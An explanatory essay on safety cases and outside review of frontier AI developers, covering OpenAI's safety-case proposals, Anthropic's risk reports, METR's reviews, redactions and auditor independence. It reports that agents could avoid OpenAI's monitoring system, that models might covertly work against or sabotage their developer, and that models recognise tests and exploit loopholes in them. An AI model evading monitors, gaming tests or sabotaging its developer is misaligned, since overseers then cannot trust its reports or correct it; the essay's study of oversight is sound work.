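In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

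Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. A control argument that relied on monitoring those runs would have been wrong. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

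Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, though the company doesn't call them that. The August 2026 report, on whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against it, uses all three kinds of argument. Its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability argument. The third, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, is an alignment argument. The fifth, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment, is a control argument.

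The strength of the third claim also depends on how independent its evidence is. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, but it calls the problem only "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent, but much less so if one mistake could affect several of them, like the shared blind spot in the example. Anthropic's list of limitations includes a possible mistake of this kind, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

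The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. The Nimrod safety case had the same problem, but Anthropic did make some of its ratings less favorable. It raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and corrected its rating on weapons.

### What METR's reviewers found

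METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It admitted at the time that its methods would not have worked if the developer had tried to game the review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

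In May METR (2026) went further and argued that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk through automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

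In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

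METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though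 a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

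### A threshold that the company declares for itself

The threshold that Anthropic told investors it had met in November is close to METR's estimate. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

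In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its two documents on the 5th. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote a day later that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic made its own announcement, based on expected progress, on the 10th. Its earlier wording to investors suggests that it would have made the same announcement without the reviewers.

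The data on observed progress could not have settled the matter. METR's main analysis of test scores gave an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell whether a company is above or below a threshold of two.

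Because expected progress also counts, the decision depended on Anthropic's own judgement. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed once an outside reviewer with full access could not rule out that it had been. METR's finding about July would have been enough to meet that rule.

### Who chooses, pays and overrules the reviewer

METR's independence from Anthropic has grown. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. They based the review on the internal report alone.

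Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms in October, including access for METR's team similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can no longer veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but METR may disclose that it has done so, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The November assessment drew on far more evidence than the older review, which was based on one document and published in full, but readers could see much less of that evidence.

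| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can overrule or censor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by veto or redaction |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic, by redaction only |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | Not settled |
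| European AI Office | The law | The public | The courts |
| Licensed private auditor (proposed) | Usually the company, from an approved list | The company | The licensing body |

METR took no payment for the November assessment, but its work depends on companies giving it access. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. A company might refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrassed it too badly. METR has nonetheless rejected one of Anthropic's arguments and criticised another, which is some evidence that this dependence has not compromised its judgment.

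Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that is also Anthropic's business partner. Accenture is far too large to depend on income from the partnership, but the people who run the partnership might still prefer a favourable report. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, though Claude's behaviour is what is in question.

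Several proposals would move some of these choices to the government. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a broader version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to achieve them.

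Even a licensed auditor has a conflict of interest if the company under review chooses and pays it. New Zealand's private building certifiers had government approval, but they competed for builders' business and passed many of the houses that later rotted.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose some factories for a different system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

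The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than the risk from an AI model. Still, a fund that all the large AI companies paid into, with a public body assigning the auditors, would be easier to implement than most proposals for regulating AI. The main obstacle would be finding enough auditors.

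### What reviewers can't yet measure or publish

Outside reviewers need good evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A safety case that depends on such tests might give a company unearned confidence, which could be worse than having no safety case. METR's review in May partly answers this worry, because finding a bad argument takes less science than proving a system safe. Its reviewers could not measure the risk any better than Anthropic could, but they could see that a small staff survey did not support the conclusion.

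Secrecy is harder to get around. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research would also help its rivals. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would redact the same passages, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. A second team could review the same evidence and report separately, so that readers need not rely on one group's judgement. A company could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when most of it would no longer help competitors. A regulator such as the European AI Office can ask for the evidence immediately, though the public then has to trust the regulator.

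Expense is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Over eleven weeks, METR put in about half a year of one person's work, and Anthropic staff spent time answering questions. The 186-page August risk report must have cost a good deal more, but still little compared with training a frontier model. Smaller developers would find the same demands much harder to meet, and Haddon-Cave's advice to keep the document in proportion to the risk applies to them. Spending more also won't quickly increase the number of qualified reviewers. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's new arrangement that access matters, but so do the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.
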